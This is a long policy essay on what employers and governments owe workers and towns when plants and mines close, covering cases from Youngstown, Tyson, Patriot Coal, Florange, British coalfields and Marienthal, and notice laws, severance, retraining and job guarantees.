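On 27 November 1979, Frank Georges, a steelworker near Youngstown, Ohio, bought a house. Driving home from the bank, he heard on the radio that U.S. Steel was closing its two local mills, which employed 3,500 people. Georges and other workers sued the company, and their union branches, their congressman and Ohio's attorney general joined the suit. The federal appeals court's ruling in *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (6th Cir. 1980) shows how little a court could do for them.

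The workers mainly argued that the company had promised to keep the mills open if they made a profit. Nobody had signed such a contract, so the workers relied on promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce an informal promise if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, those others did act on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid an injustice. For two years, managers had used an internal telephone line to tell workers that the mills' survival depended on profits. The workers responded by raising output, merging jobs and accepting unpopular shifts. In June 1979 the company's chairman said on television that Youngstown was profitable.

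The case depended on the meaning of "profitable". U.S. Steel expected the mills' 1980 revenue to exceed the variable costs of making the steel by $32.4 million, and the workers called this margin a profit. But the company also counted about $41.8 million of other costs, such as depreciation, selling and administration, leaving a loss of $9.4 million. The trial judge found the company's definition reasonable for such a vague oral promise. The appeals court agreed, adding that a firm with many plants would soon go bankrupt if it ignored its shared costs.

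That was a harsh result for workers whose own managers had congratulated them on their profits. The workers pointed out that local management had used their definition of profit when it set targets, but the Sixth Circuit held that they could not reasonably have relied on that definition. Winning might not have helped them for long, because a promise to keep the mills open while they made money would have lapsed once they became unprofitable. The chairman testified that the mills had lost about $300,000 in the first ten months of 1979.

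The workers' other claim was much bolder. At a hearing in February 1980, the trial judge said it seemed to him that a property right had arisen from the long relationship between the steel industry and the valley. *First of Thousands* (Freeman, 2015) recounts that the workers' lawyer, Staughton Lynd, then added this right to the complaint. Lynd compared it to an easement, a right to use someone else's property, such as a path across a neighbour's field. The right would have required U.S. Steel to help preserve steelmaking in the valley, to count the cost of rehabilitating the community as part of the cost of closing, and not to leave the area in a state of waste. *Remembering Local 1330* (Lynd, 2011) argues that the company should not be able to throw all this away "like an orange peel".

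The judge himself concluded that no existing law recognised the right, and the appeals court could find no constitutional provision, statute or precedent that did. It had already rejected a similar claim by a man who lost his job of 30 years when an appliance factory moved from Michigan to Arkansas. The steelworkers also cited *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 Supreme Court case about the price of storing grain. The appeals court replied that *Munn* let legislatures regulate private business but did not let judges do so without a law.

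The easement would also have been difficult to put into practice. An easement usually limits what an owner can do with land, but this one would have required a company to spend money. A judge would have had to decide who held the right, how much rehabilitation cost and when the company had paid enough.

### Sixty days' notice

The appeals court left the problem to legislatures, and Congress was already considering it. A 1979 Senate bill would have made employers give notice and then provide partial pay and benefits for a year. Other early proposals would have required up to 180 days' notice, according to U.S. Senate testimony that traced the eventual law to steel closures in places like Youngstown. President Reagan opposed the idea in principle but did not veto the final bill in an election year, as the Cato Institute's *Why WARN* describes.

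The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers and recent hires, to give 60 days' written notice when a shutdown puts 50 or more people at one site out of work. The notice must go to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. If the site stays open, the employer must give notice only if it lays off at least 500 people, or at least 50 who make up a third of the workforce. A plant with 2,000 workers could therefore lay off 499 without warning. An employer that replaces its workers with machines a few at a time may never have to give notice.

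Employers can also give shorter notice in three situations. A failing company may stay quiet while it looks for money or business that could save the plant, if it reasonably believes that an announcement would scare off the source. The other two exceptions are for natural disasters and for business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen.

An employer that violates the WARN Act owes each worker pay and benefits for each day of notice it failed to give, up to 60 days. It can also owe the local government up to $500 a day, unless it pays the workers within three weeks. Federal courts cannot use the Act to stop a closure.

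Sixty days of pay for the 3,212 workers at the Tyson plant in Lexington comes to about $33 million, based on wage estimates by University of Nebraska economists. Owing that amount is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because an employer that obeyed the law would have paid the same wages. An employer that breaks the law loses only the work it would have received in return, which matters little if it has no use for that work. If it thinks its workers might not sue, it could even save money by ignoring the Act.

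Many employers ignored the notice requirement, at least in 2001. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) that only 24% of that year's 8,350 closures and mass layoffs appeared to come under the Act. Employers gave notice in 36% of those cases, and about two-thirds of the notices gave the full 60 days that Congress had intended. So only about a quarter of the covered events, or 6% of the total, came with full notice. Notice was more common for closures, at 46% of those covered, than for layoffs. No government agency enforces the Act, so workers have to sue, and some employers asked them to sign away their rights.

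Employers can also pay workers for the 60 days instead of warning them, because the Act deducts that pay from what they owe. On 13 August 2026, Tyson closed its beef plant in Joslin, Illinois, with immediate effect. Workers on the afternoon shift arrived to find it shut, according to Jacobin's *Tyson Shuttered a Plant and Laid Off 2,500 Workers Overnight* (2026). How much Tyson owed them under the Act would depend on whether it could claim an exception and how much it paid them afterwards. But being paid afterwards does not let a family put off buying a house, as Frank Georges could have done with a few weeks' warning.

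### Nebraska's extra month

After the Lexington closure, residents collected almost 1,000 signatures for a state notice law, the Kansas City Fed reports. The original bill covered employers with 25 or more workers, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB921* (2026). Chambers of commerce, grocers and a small-business federation opposed it. The version that passed requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 90 days' notice before closing a site or laying off 100 of them. Littler's *Nebraska Enacts State Mini-WARN Act* (2026) counts 16 states with their own notice laws. The House of Representatives voted for a national 90-day rule in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, but the federal period is still 60 days.

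Employers must post the notice in every language that at least 5% of the workforce speaks, which would have mattered in Lexington. But Seyfarth's *Nebraska Joins the Mini‑WARN Movement by Enacting New Workforce Reduction Law* (2026) describes a fine of only $100 at most for each day of a violation, with no right for workers to sue. If the fine applies once a day and not once per worker, an employer that gave the federal 60 days' notice but not the other 30 would owe $3,000, while 30 days of wages at the Lexington plant came to about $17 million. A large employer that obeys will probably do so to protect its reputation.

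### Severance and the German social plan

American federal law does not require severance pay. The steelworkers' union had negotiated some at Youngstown, but it was capped at eight weeks' pay, which a worker reached after ten years. WARN Firehose notes that New Jersey and Maine are exceptions among the states. Both generally require large employers that close a site to pay a week's wages for each year of service, so someone with 30 years gets 30 weeks' wages.

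In Germany the same worker might get 15 months' pay. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer with more than 20 employees must negotiate with the works council, a body the employees elect, before closing a plant. They discuss whether and how to close it, and then a "social plan" to compensate workers for what they lose. A common starting point is half a month's pay per year of service, and the plan can also pay for retraining or moving. If the two sides cannot agree on the plan, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can impose one, but it cannot forbid the closure.

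This gives workers something to bargain with even when the employer no longer needs them. But the board has to consider what the company can afford, and a workplace without a works council usually gets no social plan. New companies are mostly exempt from imposed plans for their first four years. In insolvency, the law limits the total to two and a half months' pay per dismissed worker, and normally to a third of the money that would otherwise go to creditors. Workers at the weakest firms therefore get the least money, and they are also likely to have had little warning.

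### Must the owner look for a buyer?

A town would usually rather have a new employer than compensation. The Youngstown workers wanted to buy the mills through a community corporation, but U.S. Steel's chairman said the company would not sell to a government-subsidized competitor. The Sixth Circuit helped the workers only on this point, sending their antitrust claim back for trial because it knew of no precedent for refusing to deal with a buyer on those grounds. But the workers had no binding offer or secure financing, and their plan to run the mills never succeeded.

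France requires large companies to look for a buyer before they close a site and lay off its workers. In 2012, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal decided to close its last two blast furnaces at Florange, in Lorraine, and the government tried and failed to find another operator. The "Florange law" followed in March 2014 and applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees. They must notify the works council and public officials, give bidders the information they need, and explain why they turned down any offer.

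The version of the law that Parliament passed also let a commercial court fine a company that refused a serious offer without good reason. The fine could reach 20 times the monthly minimum wage for each lost job, or roughly €29 million for a plant with 1,000 workers, but the law capped it at 2% of the company's annual sales. The Constitutional Council struck down this part days before the law took effect, ruling that it violated property rights and the freedom to run a business. The company must still search for a buyer, and if it doesn't, the state can ask it to repay some public subsidies from the previous two years.

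An owner can therefore search properly for a buyer and still keep the plant closed. The owner may benefit from doing so if the most likely buyer would compete with its other plants. Even the original law could not have secured a sale if nobody wanted the site.

### Pullman's houses

An employer that owned its workers' homes could leave them without a landlord or even a water supply when it left town. But the best-known ruling on company housing involved a company that wanted to stay. After the Pullman strike, the attorney general of Illinois sued the company for using powers that its charter did not grant. In October 1898, the Supreme Court of Illinois overturned a judgment that had favoured the company, with three judges dissenting (*People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*).

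The charter let Pullman make railway cars and own the real estate it needed for that business. Pullman argued that this included the town, because the site had no more than 25 houses within two miles and skilled workers would not have come without homes. The court replied that Chicago was only a few miles away by rail, so private builders would have met the demand. It distinguished Pullman from remote mines and sawmills, where a company might have to house its workers. It also objected in principle to one corporation owning a town's streets, schools and shops, calling this "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions".

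The company sold the houses over roughly the next decade. Tenants got a chance to buy, or a landlord who was not also their employer, but the ruling gave them no compensation and no claim on the company if it closed the factory. The ruling would have done even less for miners in a place like Gary, West Virginia, because the court allowed company housing where the workplace was remote.

American law still has no general rule about what a departing employer owes its tenants beyond the terms of an ordinary lease. Many coal companies sold miners the houses they rented as the mines declined. These sales passed on the repairs and the risk that the house would soon be worth nothing, though a low price could make them look generous.

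### How the miners' health care became a public cost

An employer's legacy obligations are the pensions, health care and clean-up it still owes after production ends. Since 1974, American law has required companies to put money aside for the pensions they promise. It does not require them to do the same for retirees' health care, so that promise depends much more on the company surviving.

The coal miners' union won its welfare fund in 1946. By the late 1970s, the union's contracts made each company responsible for its own retirees' health care, while a shared fund covered "orphans", the retirees whose companies had gone. As more companies closed or stopped signing union contracts, the remaining ones had to pay for more orphans. In early 1988 the coal company Pittston, whose union contract had just expired, cut off health care for about 1,500 retired and disabled miners and widows. Its miners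 worked without a contract for over a year, then went on strike from April 1989 to February 1990.

Congress responded with the Coal Act of 1992. It assigned retirees to companies that had once employed them, or to related firms, and made those companies pay even if they had left the union agreement or the coal business. Money from the miners' pension fund and interest on a federal fund for cleaning up old mines helped pay for the orphaned retirees. The Act went much further than the Youngstown court had, but in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* that Congress could not charge a company that had stopped mining coal in the 1960s, before the industry made its most generous promises.

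Then companies began to move the obligations to other companies. In 2007 Peabody Energy put many of its unionised eastern mines into a new company, Patriot Coal, and gave Patriot's shares to its own shareholders. Patriot took on a large part of Peabody's debt to retirees. The next year it bought Magnum Coal, which owned mines formerly owned by Arch Coal, another big producer, and had its own obligations to retired miners.

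Suppose a company has $3 billion of assets and owes its retirees $1 billion. It moves $300 million of the assets and $400 million of the obligations into a new firm. The old company now has $2.7 billion to cover $600 million, while the new firm starts $100 million short. The retirees are owed the same amounts as before, but those whose claims were moved can now collect only from the new firm's $300 million. Courts can undo a transfer that leaves a firm insolvent, but someone has to sue in time and prove what the assets were worth.

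Patriot's finances were harder to judge than those in this example. Coal prices and Patriot's shares both rose sharply in 2008, so investors, at least, did not think the company was bound to fail. Cheap natural gas and weak demand then hurt its high-cost mines, and it went bankrupt in July 2012. The union said that more than 90% of the retirees who depended on Patriot had never worked for it.

Bankruptcy law let Patriot ask a judge to change its union contracts and cut its retirees' health care, and the judge agreed in 2013. Patriot would instead pay into a separate trust, with no guarantee that the trust could afford the same benefits. After protests and a lawsuit, Peabody agreed to contribute $310 million over four years. Patriot went bankrupt again in 2015, and Peabody went bankrupt in 2016 and paid less than it had agreed to.

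The cost then fell to taxpayers. Congress had already begun using general federal revenue in 2006 for the health care of miners whose employers had gone out of business. In 2017 it permanently extended this help to more than 20,000 people whose companies had gone bankrupt, including Patriot's retirees. The miners' main pension plan was also running out of money because it had lost heavily in the 2008 financial crisis and had few working miners left to support it. When Murray Energy, the last large company paying in, filed for bankruptcy in October 2019, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Miners Act within two months. The act let the Treasury make up the plan's shortfall, covered the health care of more miners from failed companies, and raised the yearly limit on such federal spending from $490 million to $750 million.

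Spinning off Patriot made it easier for Peabody to shed its obligations to retirees, but it was not the only reason the public had to pay. Peabody's own bankruptcy suggests that the promise to retirees would have been in danger even without the spin-off. The miners were also unusually lucky to have a national union and senators from both parties on their side. Retirees from most failed companies have no health care law like the one that protects the miners.

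### Why clean-up bonds fall short

With the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, Congress tried to secure the money for restoring mined land before a coal company could leave. A company must post a bond before it gets a permit. If it fails to restore the land, the regulator takes the bond and does the work. The bond is supposed to cover the whole cost.

Some states accepted "self-bonds", which were little more than a promise from a company that looked financially healthy. In 2015 and 2016, Peabody, Arch and a third large producer, Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt with over $2 billion of self-bonds between them. The companies agreed to replace these bonds with better security as they reorganised, so the public did not have to pay. If they had shut down for good, it might have had to.

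Other states pool the risk. West Virginia limits a company's bond to $5,000 an acre and relies on a fund supported by a tax on coal to pay the rest. This works if only a few small companies fail at a time. But ERP Environmental Fund, a company that took over many of Patriot's old mines after Patriot's second bankruptcy, ran out of money in 2020. The state asked a court to appoint someone to run ERP because taking over its more than 100 permits could have bankrupted the state's fund.

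Polluted water is an even harder problem, since it can flow from a closed mine for generations. Suppose a mine covers 1,000 acres and needs $500,000 of water treatment every year. A bond at West Virginia's limit would provide $5 million, enough for ten years. The state would need about $16.7 million, invested at 3% after inflation, to pay for treatment indefinitely. A company can also delay the expense by calling a mine idle instead of closed. Meanwhile, the coal that might have paid for the clean-up loses value.

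Bonds still provide some money for cleanup when a company disappears, but most displaced workers can't count on similar protection. The bonds don't cover mines abandoned before 1977. A fee on current coal production pays for cleaning those up, and Congress added $11.3 billion of public money in 2021.

### Should employers owe more?

The argument for stronger duties is that an employer ignores costs that fall on other people. Suppose that closing a plant today instead of in six months saves the employer $4 million but costs workers and the town $6 million because they have no time to prepare. The employer will close it today, for a combined loss of $2 million. If the employer had to pay the $6 million, it would wait. If waiting would instead cost it $9 million, it would pay the $6 million and close at once, which would also be cheaper overall.

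The standard objection to mandatory severance comes from the economist Edward Lazear, who argued in 1990 that private contracts can undo it. If the law makes a firm pay a worker $10,000 when the job ends, the firm can offer $10,000 less in wages beforehand, so the worker gains only a kind of forced saving. This assumes that workers understand the risk and can bargain over it, which is doubtful in a town with one large employer.

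There is good evidence that requiring employers to give longer notice can help workers. In Sweden, collective agreements give workers longer notice if they are laid off after turning 55. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, compared workers on either side of that birthday. Those with the right to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. Each extra month of notice raised their later wages by 1.7%. Larger severance payments, by contrast, made people take longer to find work and did not improve their pay.

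Notice seems to work because people search more effectively while they still have a job. Firms rarely offer it voluntarily, since they bear the cost and the worker gets most of the benefit. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that a worker's productivity falls by about a third after the announcement, and that firms keep some jobs going for too long. Even so, the notice extension produced gains worth about 1.2 months of earnings, with a net benefit of about 0.3 months.

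These results might not carry over to a town where 3,000 people get the same notice on the same day. They would compete for the few jobs nearby, so looking early might help each of them less. But the Swedish estimate leaves out what a town could do with more time, such as cancelling a new school building or approaching other employers before the workers leave. Severance may be worth paying even if it slows the search for work, because it can cover a mortgage shortfall or a move.

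Stronger duties could also discourage employers from coming. A firm choosing between two towns will consider what it would cost to leave each one, and a poor town may not be able to risk losing the plant to the other. A large payment due on closure can push a failing firm into bankruptcy sooner, and its workers then have to compete with its lenders for whatever is left.

Collecting the money in advance protects it if the employer goes bankrupt. An employer that paid 1% of wages into an outside account for 20 years would have saved about ten weeks' pay per worker, before interest, and its creditors could not claim the money. The workers would probably bear part of the cost through lower wages.

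## Do benefits, retraining and guaranteed jobs make up for the loss?

Workers who get little from a departing employer have to rely on public programmes. The United States paid for retraining, and Britain relied mostly on sickness benefits. One Austrian town offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for nine months.

### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is an American programme for people who lost jobs or hours because of imports or because their employer moved production abroad. It dates from 1962 and has served more than 5 million workers since 1974, according to the United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024).

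Workers from a plant applied as a group, and an investigator at the Department of Labor decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. If the department certified the group, its members could get training for up to three years and extended unemployment pay while they studied (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). The income support could last 130 weeks, compared with the usual 26 weeks of unemployment insurance. Workers could also get money for job searches and moving, and those aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could have their wages topped up.

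The trade test shut out many people with the same needs. Tyson closed its Lexington plant because cattle were scarce, so its workers would probably have failed the test, as would a coal miner who lost his job to a machine. The test makes more sense politically. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three aims for the programme: easing workers' transition, compensating them, and reducing political pressure for protectionism. Congress usually renewed TAA alongside laws that lowered tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*. Workers who feared imports could help to block a trade deal, but there was no similar bill for workers who feared machines to oppose.

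### Did retraining raise pay?

Workers who sign up for long training courses differ from those who find a job within a week, so comparing their later pay is a poor way to measure the training's effect. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, avoided this problem by using differences in leniency between investigators, who were assigned to cases almost at random.

Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of cases and a strict one approves 60% of similar cases. Over the next ten years, workers assigned to the lenient investigator earn $10,000 more on average. The extra approvals, which make up 20% of cases, must account for the whole difference, so each raised a worker's earnings by an average of $50,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.2).

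The actual estimate was also $50,000. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (2022), a later version of the study, used Census data on 300,000 workers. Approved workers were more likely to be in the labour force and had higher incomes. But the yearly gain shrank to nothing by the end of the decade, either because the new skills lost their value or because unapproved workers caught up.

A worker who earned $40,000 a year and whose pay stayed 25% lower, about the loss that Jacobson and colleagues found in Pennsylvania after five years, would lose $100,000 over ten years. TAA would make up half of that, and none of the losses after the tenth year.

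The $50,000 gain applies to borderline cases, which another investigator might have decided differently. Workers with an obvious claim could have gained more or less. In the hardest-hit regions, approval also made workers more likely to change industry and to move somewhere with better opportunities. This is encouraging, since so few of the workers hurt by Chinese imports moved, but it doesn't help the towns they leave.

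Earlier evaluations were much less favourable. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urged Congress to let the programme expire, cites a 2012 evaluation and three older ones that found it did not improve participants' employment. None of the four assigned workers at random. If people who took up retraining already had worse prospects than the comparison group, these studies could have missed a benefit. Hyman's study largely avoids that problem and probably deserves more weight.

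### What is left of TAA in 2026?

TAA's authorisation expired in 2021. A more limited version ran for a year, and the Labor Department has not investigated any new applications since 1 July 2022. Workers it certified before then can claim training for the rest of their lives. They include 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel facility closed in 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

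Annual funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $47 million in 2026, and the department has asked for $28.8 million for 2027. Most of the requested money would pay for keeping offices ready, because states must maintain the programme even in years when nobody uses it.

About 74% of people who left the programme had a job two quarters later, according to the department's 2025 figures. The figures have no comparison group, so they don't show whether TAA helped. Many of these people had started years after losing their jobs, and the department says workers do better the sooner they begin training. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), which draws lessons from TAA for workers displaced by AI, also makes speed one of its main principles. A bill to revive TAA, with 29 Democratic sponsors, went to a House committee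 in March 2026 and is still there, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

### How job loss became sickness in the British coalfields

By 1995, after a decade of pit closures, fewer people in the British coalfields were claiming unemployment benefits than ten years earlier. Times Higher Education reported that official unemployment in pit villages was 10 to 15%. It also reported that Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University thought the real rate among men could be 30% if it included those who had retired early, registered as permanently sick or joined government training schemes.

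Incapacity benefits go to people whose illness or disability is serious enough that the state does not make them look for work, even if they could still do some jobs. A miner with a bad back might manage light duties at the pit for years. When the pit closes, he has to compete with hundreds of fitter men, and nobody hires him. His claim is genuine, but he would still be working if the pit had stayed open.

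People who had never been miners could end up on these benefits too. If a fit ex-miner gets a warehouse job, someone with asthma who might have got it stays out of work and eventually claims. This helps explain why the number of claims stayed high after the miners grew old. By mid-2004, 336,000 adults in the English and Welsh coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits and only 67,000 unemployment benefits, according to a report quoted in *Mining communities, unemployment and incapacity benefits*. *Twenty years on* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) found that men's employment had recovered strongly by then, but not enough to replace all the lost coal jobs.

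Beatty and Fothergill call claimants "hidden unemployed" if they would probably have jobs in a place with full employment. They estimate the number of these claimants by comparing an area's claims with those in the most prosperous parts of Britain and adjusting for differences in health.

*The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) reports that 11.3% of working-age adults in the coalfields claimed incapacity benefits in September 2023, compared with 5.8% in South East England. The gap is 5.5 percentage points, or about 195,000 people. If poorer health explained two of those points, the other 3.5 would represent about 125,000 hidden unemployed. That estimate depends heavily on the health adjustment, which is hard to get right. If losing work made people ill, adjusting for their illness would hide some of the damage the closures did.

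Beatty, Fothergill and Gore's *Real level of unemployment 2022* puts the number of hidden unemployed in Britain at 790,000, slightly less than a third of people on incapacity benefits. This is somewhat lower than in the early 2000s. *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2023) found that the hidden unemployed were concentrated in old industrial areas and some coastal towns.

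Sheffield Hallam estimated that real unemployment in the coalfields was 7.3% of working-age adults in 2022, compared with 5.8% nationally. The official rate was 3.7% in 2023, just below the national average, so by that measure the coalfields have recovered. Dawson County's exemption from Medicaid work requirements also depends on an official unemployment rate.

Almost all the former miners have reached pension age, but about 400,000 people in the coalfields still claim incapacity benefits. In Maerdy, a Welsh village whose colliery closed in 1990, 38% of working-age adults receive an out-of-work benefit. The figure is 14% in Aylesham, a pit village in Kent, so a high claim rate is not inevitable.

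The benefit system may also keep people out of work. Incapacity benefits for people with the most severe limitations pay £5,000 a year more than unemployment benefits, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *The benefit trap* (2025). Someone who tries a job and fails at it could lose that extra money. But the same rules apply in South East England, where half as many people claim, so the rules alone can't explain the high number of claimants in the coalfields. The coalfields have only 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 73 nationally.

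These benefits kept many families going but fell far short of the lost wages. Rud and colleagues (2022) estimate that losing his job cost the average miner four to six times his previous annual pay in lifetime earnings.

### Who gets severance when a mine closes?

Help for laid-off workers can miss everyone else who depended on the mine. In *Mine closure and its impact on the community*, a study for the World Bank, Haney and Shkaratan (2003) used statistics and interviews with officials and residents to study mining communities in Romania, Russia and Ukraine five years after the mines closed. Governments had usually intended severance and similar measures only for the laid-off workers. If a mine cuts 1,000 jobs and the town loses another 430 as a result, the people who held those 430 jobs get no severance from the mine. Neither do teenagers who would have started work there the following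 year.

This was a bigger problem in the former Soviet Union because the mines also ran so many of the towns' services. At their peak, the Russian coal industry's housing, hospitals, schools and other services employed more people than mining did, according to the World Bank's *Supporting Transition in Coal Regions*. Russia's 1995 reform plan aimed to cut 100,000 mining jobs and another 175,000 as coal companies gave up these services.

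Coal companies in Russia and Ukraine also owed their workers up to six months' wages, so some of the money that governments redirected from loss-making mines to "social support" paid people for work they had already done.

Russia borrowed about $1.3 billion from the World Bank in 1996 and 1997 to support its reforms. By 2001 the government had cut coal subsidies by nearly 40% after inflation and stopped covering the mines' losses, but it spent little on repairing local services or houses damaged by mining. The coal companies, by then mostly private, were doing much better. Coal production began to rise again in 1998. Employment had already fallen from about a million in 1990 to just over 400,000, and it continued to fall.

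Polish mining municipalities could raise more revenue than others, and they increased spending on family benefits when a mine closed. *When Coal Leaves Town* (Winkler, 2021) studied 285 municipalities and found that a closure reduced men's employment rate by 3 percentage points at first and 8 in the long run. The extra spending was associated with smaller job losses early on but a slower recovery. The benefits may have kept local shops in business while making low-paid work less attractive, or the places that spent most may simply have had the worst prospects.

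### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues studied unemployment in 1931, is now part of the town of Gramatneusiedl. In October 2020, the regional employment service launched a programme there to give a job to any resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design the programme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

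Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. The employment service then tried to place them with ordinary employers, paying all of each recruit's labour costs for three months and 66% for the next nine. A new social enterprise offered jobs to anyone still without one, in work such as gardening, carpentry and childcare. Participants could propose their own projects, including a bike trail and repairs to the local museum. They could also work part-time or do lighter tasks if they had health problems.

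The jobs paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation, which was about €1,500 a month in 2020, less than half the town's average wage. People could turn down a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who got an offer after the training did. Of the 112 people who qualified by March 2024, 80 found work: 45 at the social enterprise, 22 in subsidised jobs elsewhere and 13 in ordinary jobs without a subsidy.

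To measure the effects, Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start work in December 2020. The others were due to start in April 2021. Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups in February 2021.

The early starters had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. They reported higher wellbeing, felt more active and more recognised by others, and worried less about money. They also scored somewhat better on daily structure, shared purpose and social contact, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Physical health, anxiety and depression showed no clear change. Only 43 people answered most of these questions, so the survey could have missed modest effects.

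Everyone in the programme eventually got the same offer, so Kasy and Lehner measured its longer-term effects by comparing participants with long-term unemployed people in similar towns. Over three and a half years, participants in Gramatneusiedl spent an average of 771 days in work, while those in the other towns spent 216. About 93% of the extra days were in subsidised jobs. Participants averaged 198 days in unsubsidised jobs, compared with 169 in the other towns.

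Kasy and Lehner report that the early benefits largely persisted, but the income gain looks less secure. In the February 2022 survey, participants' income was only about €136 a month higher than that of people in the other towns, and the margin of error around that estimate just reaches zero.

### What did the jobs cost?

The programme had a budget of €7.4 million, much of which the state would have spent on the participants anyway. Over the whole period, the state spent €1,092 a month on each person in Gramatneusiedl and €850 on each similar person elsewhere. The difference of €242 a month comes to about €10,000 per person over three and a half years.

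The extra cost was higher at first, then fell as people claimed fewer benefits. Up to the end of 2022 it averaged €388 a month, almost the same as Kasy and Lehner's estimate of the gain in participants' income (€390). Some of the cost came back to the state as taxes and social insurance contributions. So the programme was a good use of the money if the work had any value to participants beyond the pay, or any value to the people whose gardens and furniture they looked after.

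### What can a trial in one town show?

A job guarantee could replace ordinary jobs. If a town pays participants to maintain its gardens, for example, a private gardener might lose work. Comparing participants randomly assigned to start earlier or later can't detect this, because the gardener is in neither group. Kasy and Lehner therefore compared Gramatneusiedl with a "synthetic" town, a weighted average of similar towns that had closely matched its unemployment over the previous ten years.

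By April 2021 the programme had reduced long-term unemployment in the area by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of working-age residents. None of the 25 comparison towns had as large a fall relative to its own synthetic version. Short-term unemployment did not seem to rise, so there was no sign that participants were taking other people's jobs. People who had recently lost work also found jobs faster than those in the comparison towns, although the prospect of a guaranteed job might have led them to wait.

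The evidence that total unemployment fell is weaker. Kasy and Lehner estimate a drop of about one percentage point, but roughly three in ten of the comparison towns had a drop at least that large without any job guarantee. Any effect would also have been harder to see because the data covered a wider area than the town, and only about half of its long-term unemployed could join the programme.

The bigger problem is scale, since Gramatneusiedl had only about 60 long-term unemployed people in a labour force of around 4,000, and most other residents had jobs. In Dawson County, about 2,770 people were unemployed three months after Tyson closed. Supporting all of them at the Austrian programme's cost per person would cost about €36 million a year. Finding useful work for thousands of people would also be much harder than finding it for the 45 at the social enterprise, especially in a town that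 had just lost its biggest employer. The trial is good evidence that a job guarantee can help a small group of people whom employers have passed over, but it doesn't show that one could replace a town's main employer.

### Did people regain work or influence?

| | Income | Work | Social life | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAA | $50,000 more over ten years, but no yearly gain by the end | More people in the labour force | Hyman did not measure it | US taxpayers |
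| British incapacity benefits | Up to £5,000 a year more than unemployment benefits | Claimants do not have to look for work | No direct evidence | UK taxpayers |
| Severance in Romania, Russia and Ukraine | Usually only for laid-off workers | No job provided | Many town services lost their funding | Governments, partly with World Bank loans |
| Gramatneusiedl job guarantee | About €390 a month more until the end of 2022 | 555 more days in work, mostly subsidised | More activity and recognition | Austrian employment service and social insurance |

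These programmes dealt with people in very different situations, so the table can't show which one is best. Benefits are probably the easiest way to help many people quickly, but they don't provide the activity and recognition that participants gained in Gramatneusiedl. Retraining can help people get ordinary jobs if there are vacancies nearby or they are willing to move. The job guarantee gave people work without waiting for private employers to need them, but most of that work depended on public money.

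Benefits, retraining and guaranteed jobs didn't give people much power over what happened next. Displaced workers had the most influence while they could still disrupt something that others wanted. Ukrainian miners went on strike in the 1990s and secured early national elections. In Russia, coal unions had seats on the commission that oversaw the reforms, but the government disbanded it once the industry was mostly private. American workers got Trade Adjustment Assistance partly because Congress wanted to lower tariffs, and the programme could lapse when no trade deal depended on it. In Gramatneusiedl, participants in the job guarantee could propose a bike trail, but the employment service had already decided when the programme would end.

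## Can a town be given a new economic purpose, or should it be wound down?

Even after helping displaced workers, a government must decide whether to try to find their town a new economic purpose or stop investing and let it shrink. Economists call public spending meant to revive a particular area "place-based policy", as opposed to help that follows individuals wherever they live. How well such spending works depends heavily on where the town is, as two slaughterhouse closures in New Zealand show.

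### Patea and Whakatu

In the early 1980s, New Zealand's government deregulated a meat industry that had more plants than it needed. The slaughterhouse in Patea closed in September 1982, and the one in Whakatu stopped slaughtering in October 1986. In *Spatial Effects of 'Mill' Closures*, Grimes and Young (2009) compared each town with its surrounding district and with three other towns that kept their meat plants.

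| | Patea | Whakatu |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in 1981 | 1,983 | 936 |
| Distance to the nearest city | 61 km | 7 km |
| Jobs lost at the plant | 800 | about 1,600 |
| Plant workers who lived in the town | 65% | 4% |
| Relative change in population, first five years | −28% | −13% to −19% |
| Relative change in residents aged 25 to 44, first five years | −27% to −31% | −6% to −15% |
| Population after 15 years | well below trend | above trend |

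By 2006, employment in Patea had fallen by about half relative to the comparison areas. Whakatu's employment returned to trend within about ten years of the closure. Grimes and Young attribute the difference mainly to location, because people could live in Whakatu and work in Hastings, a city of more than 50,000, while Patea was a 48-minute drive from the nearest city.

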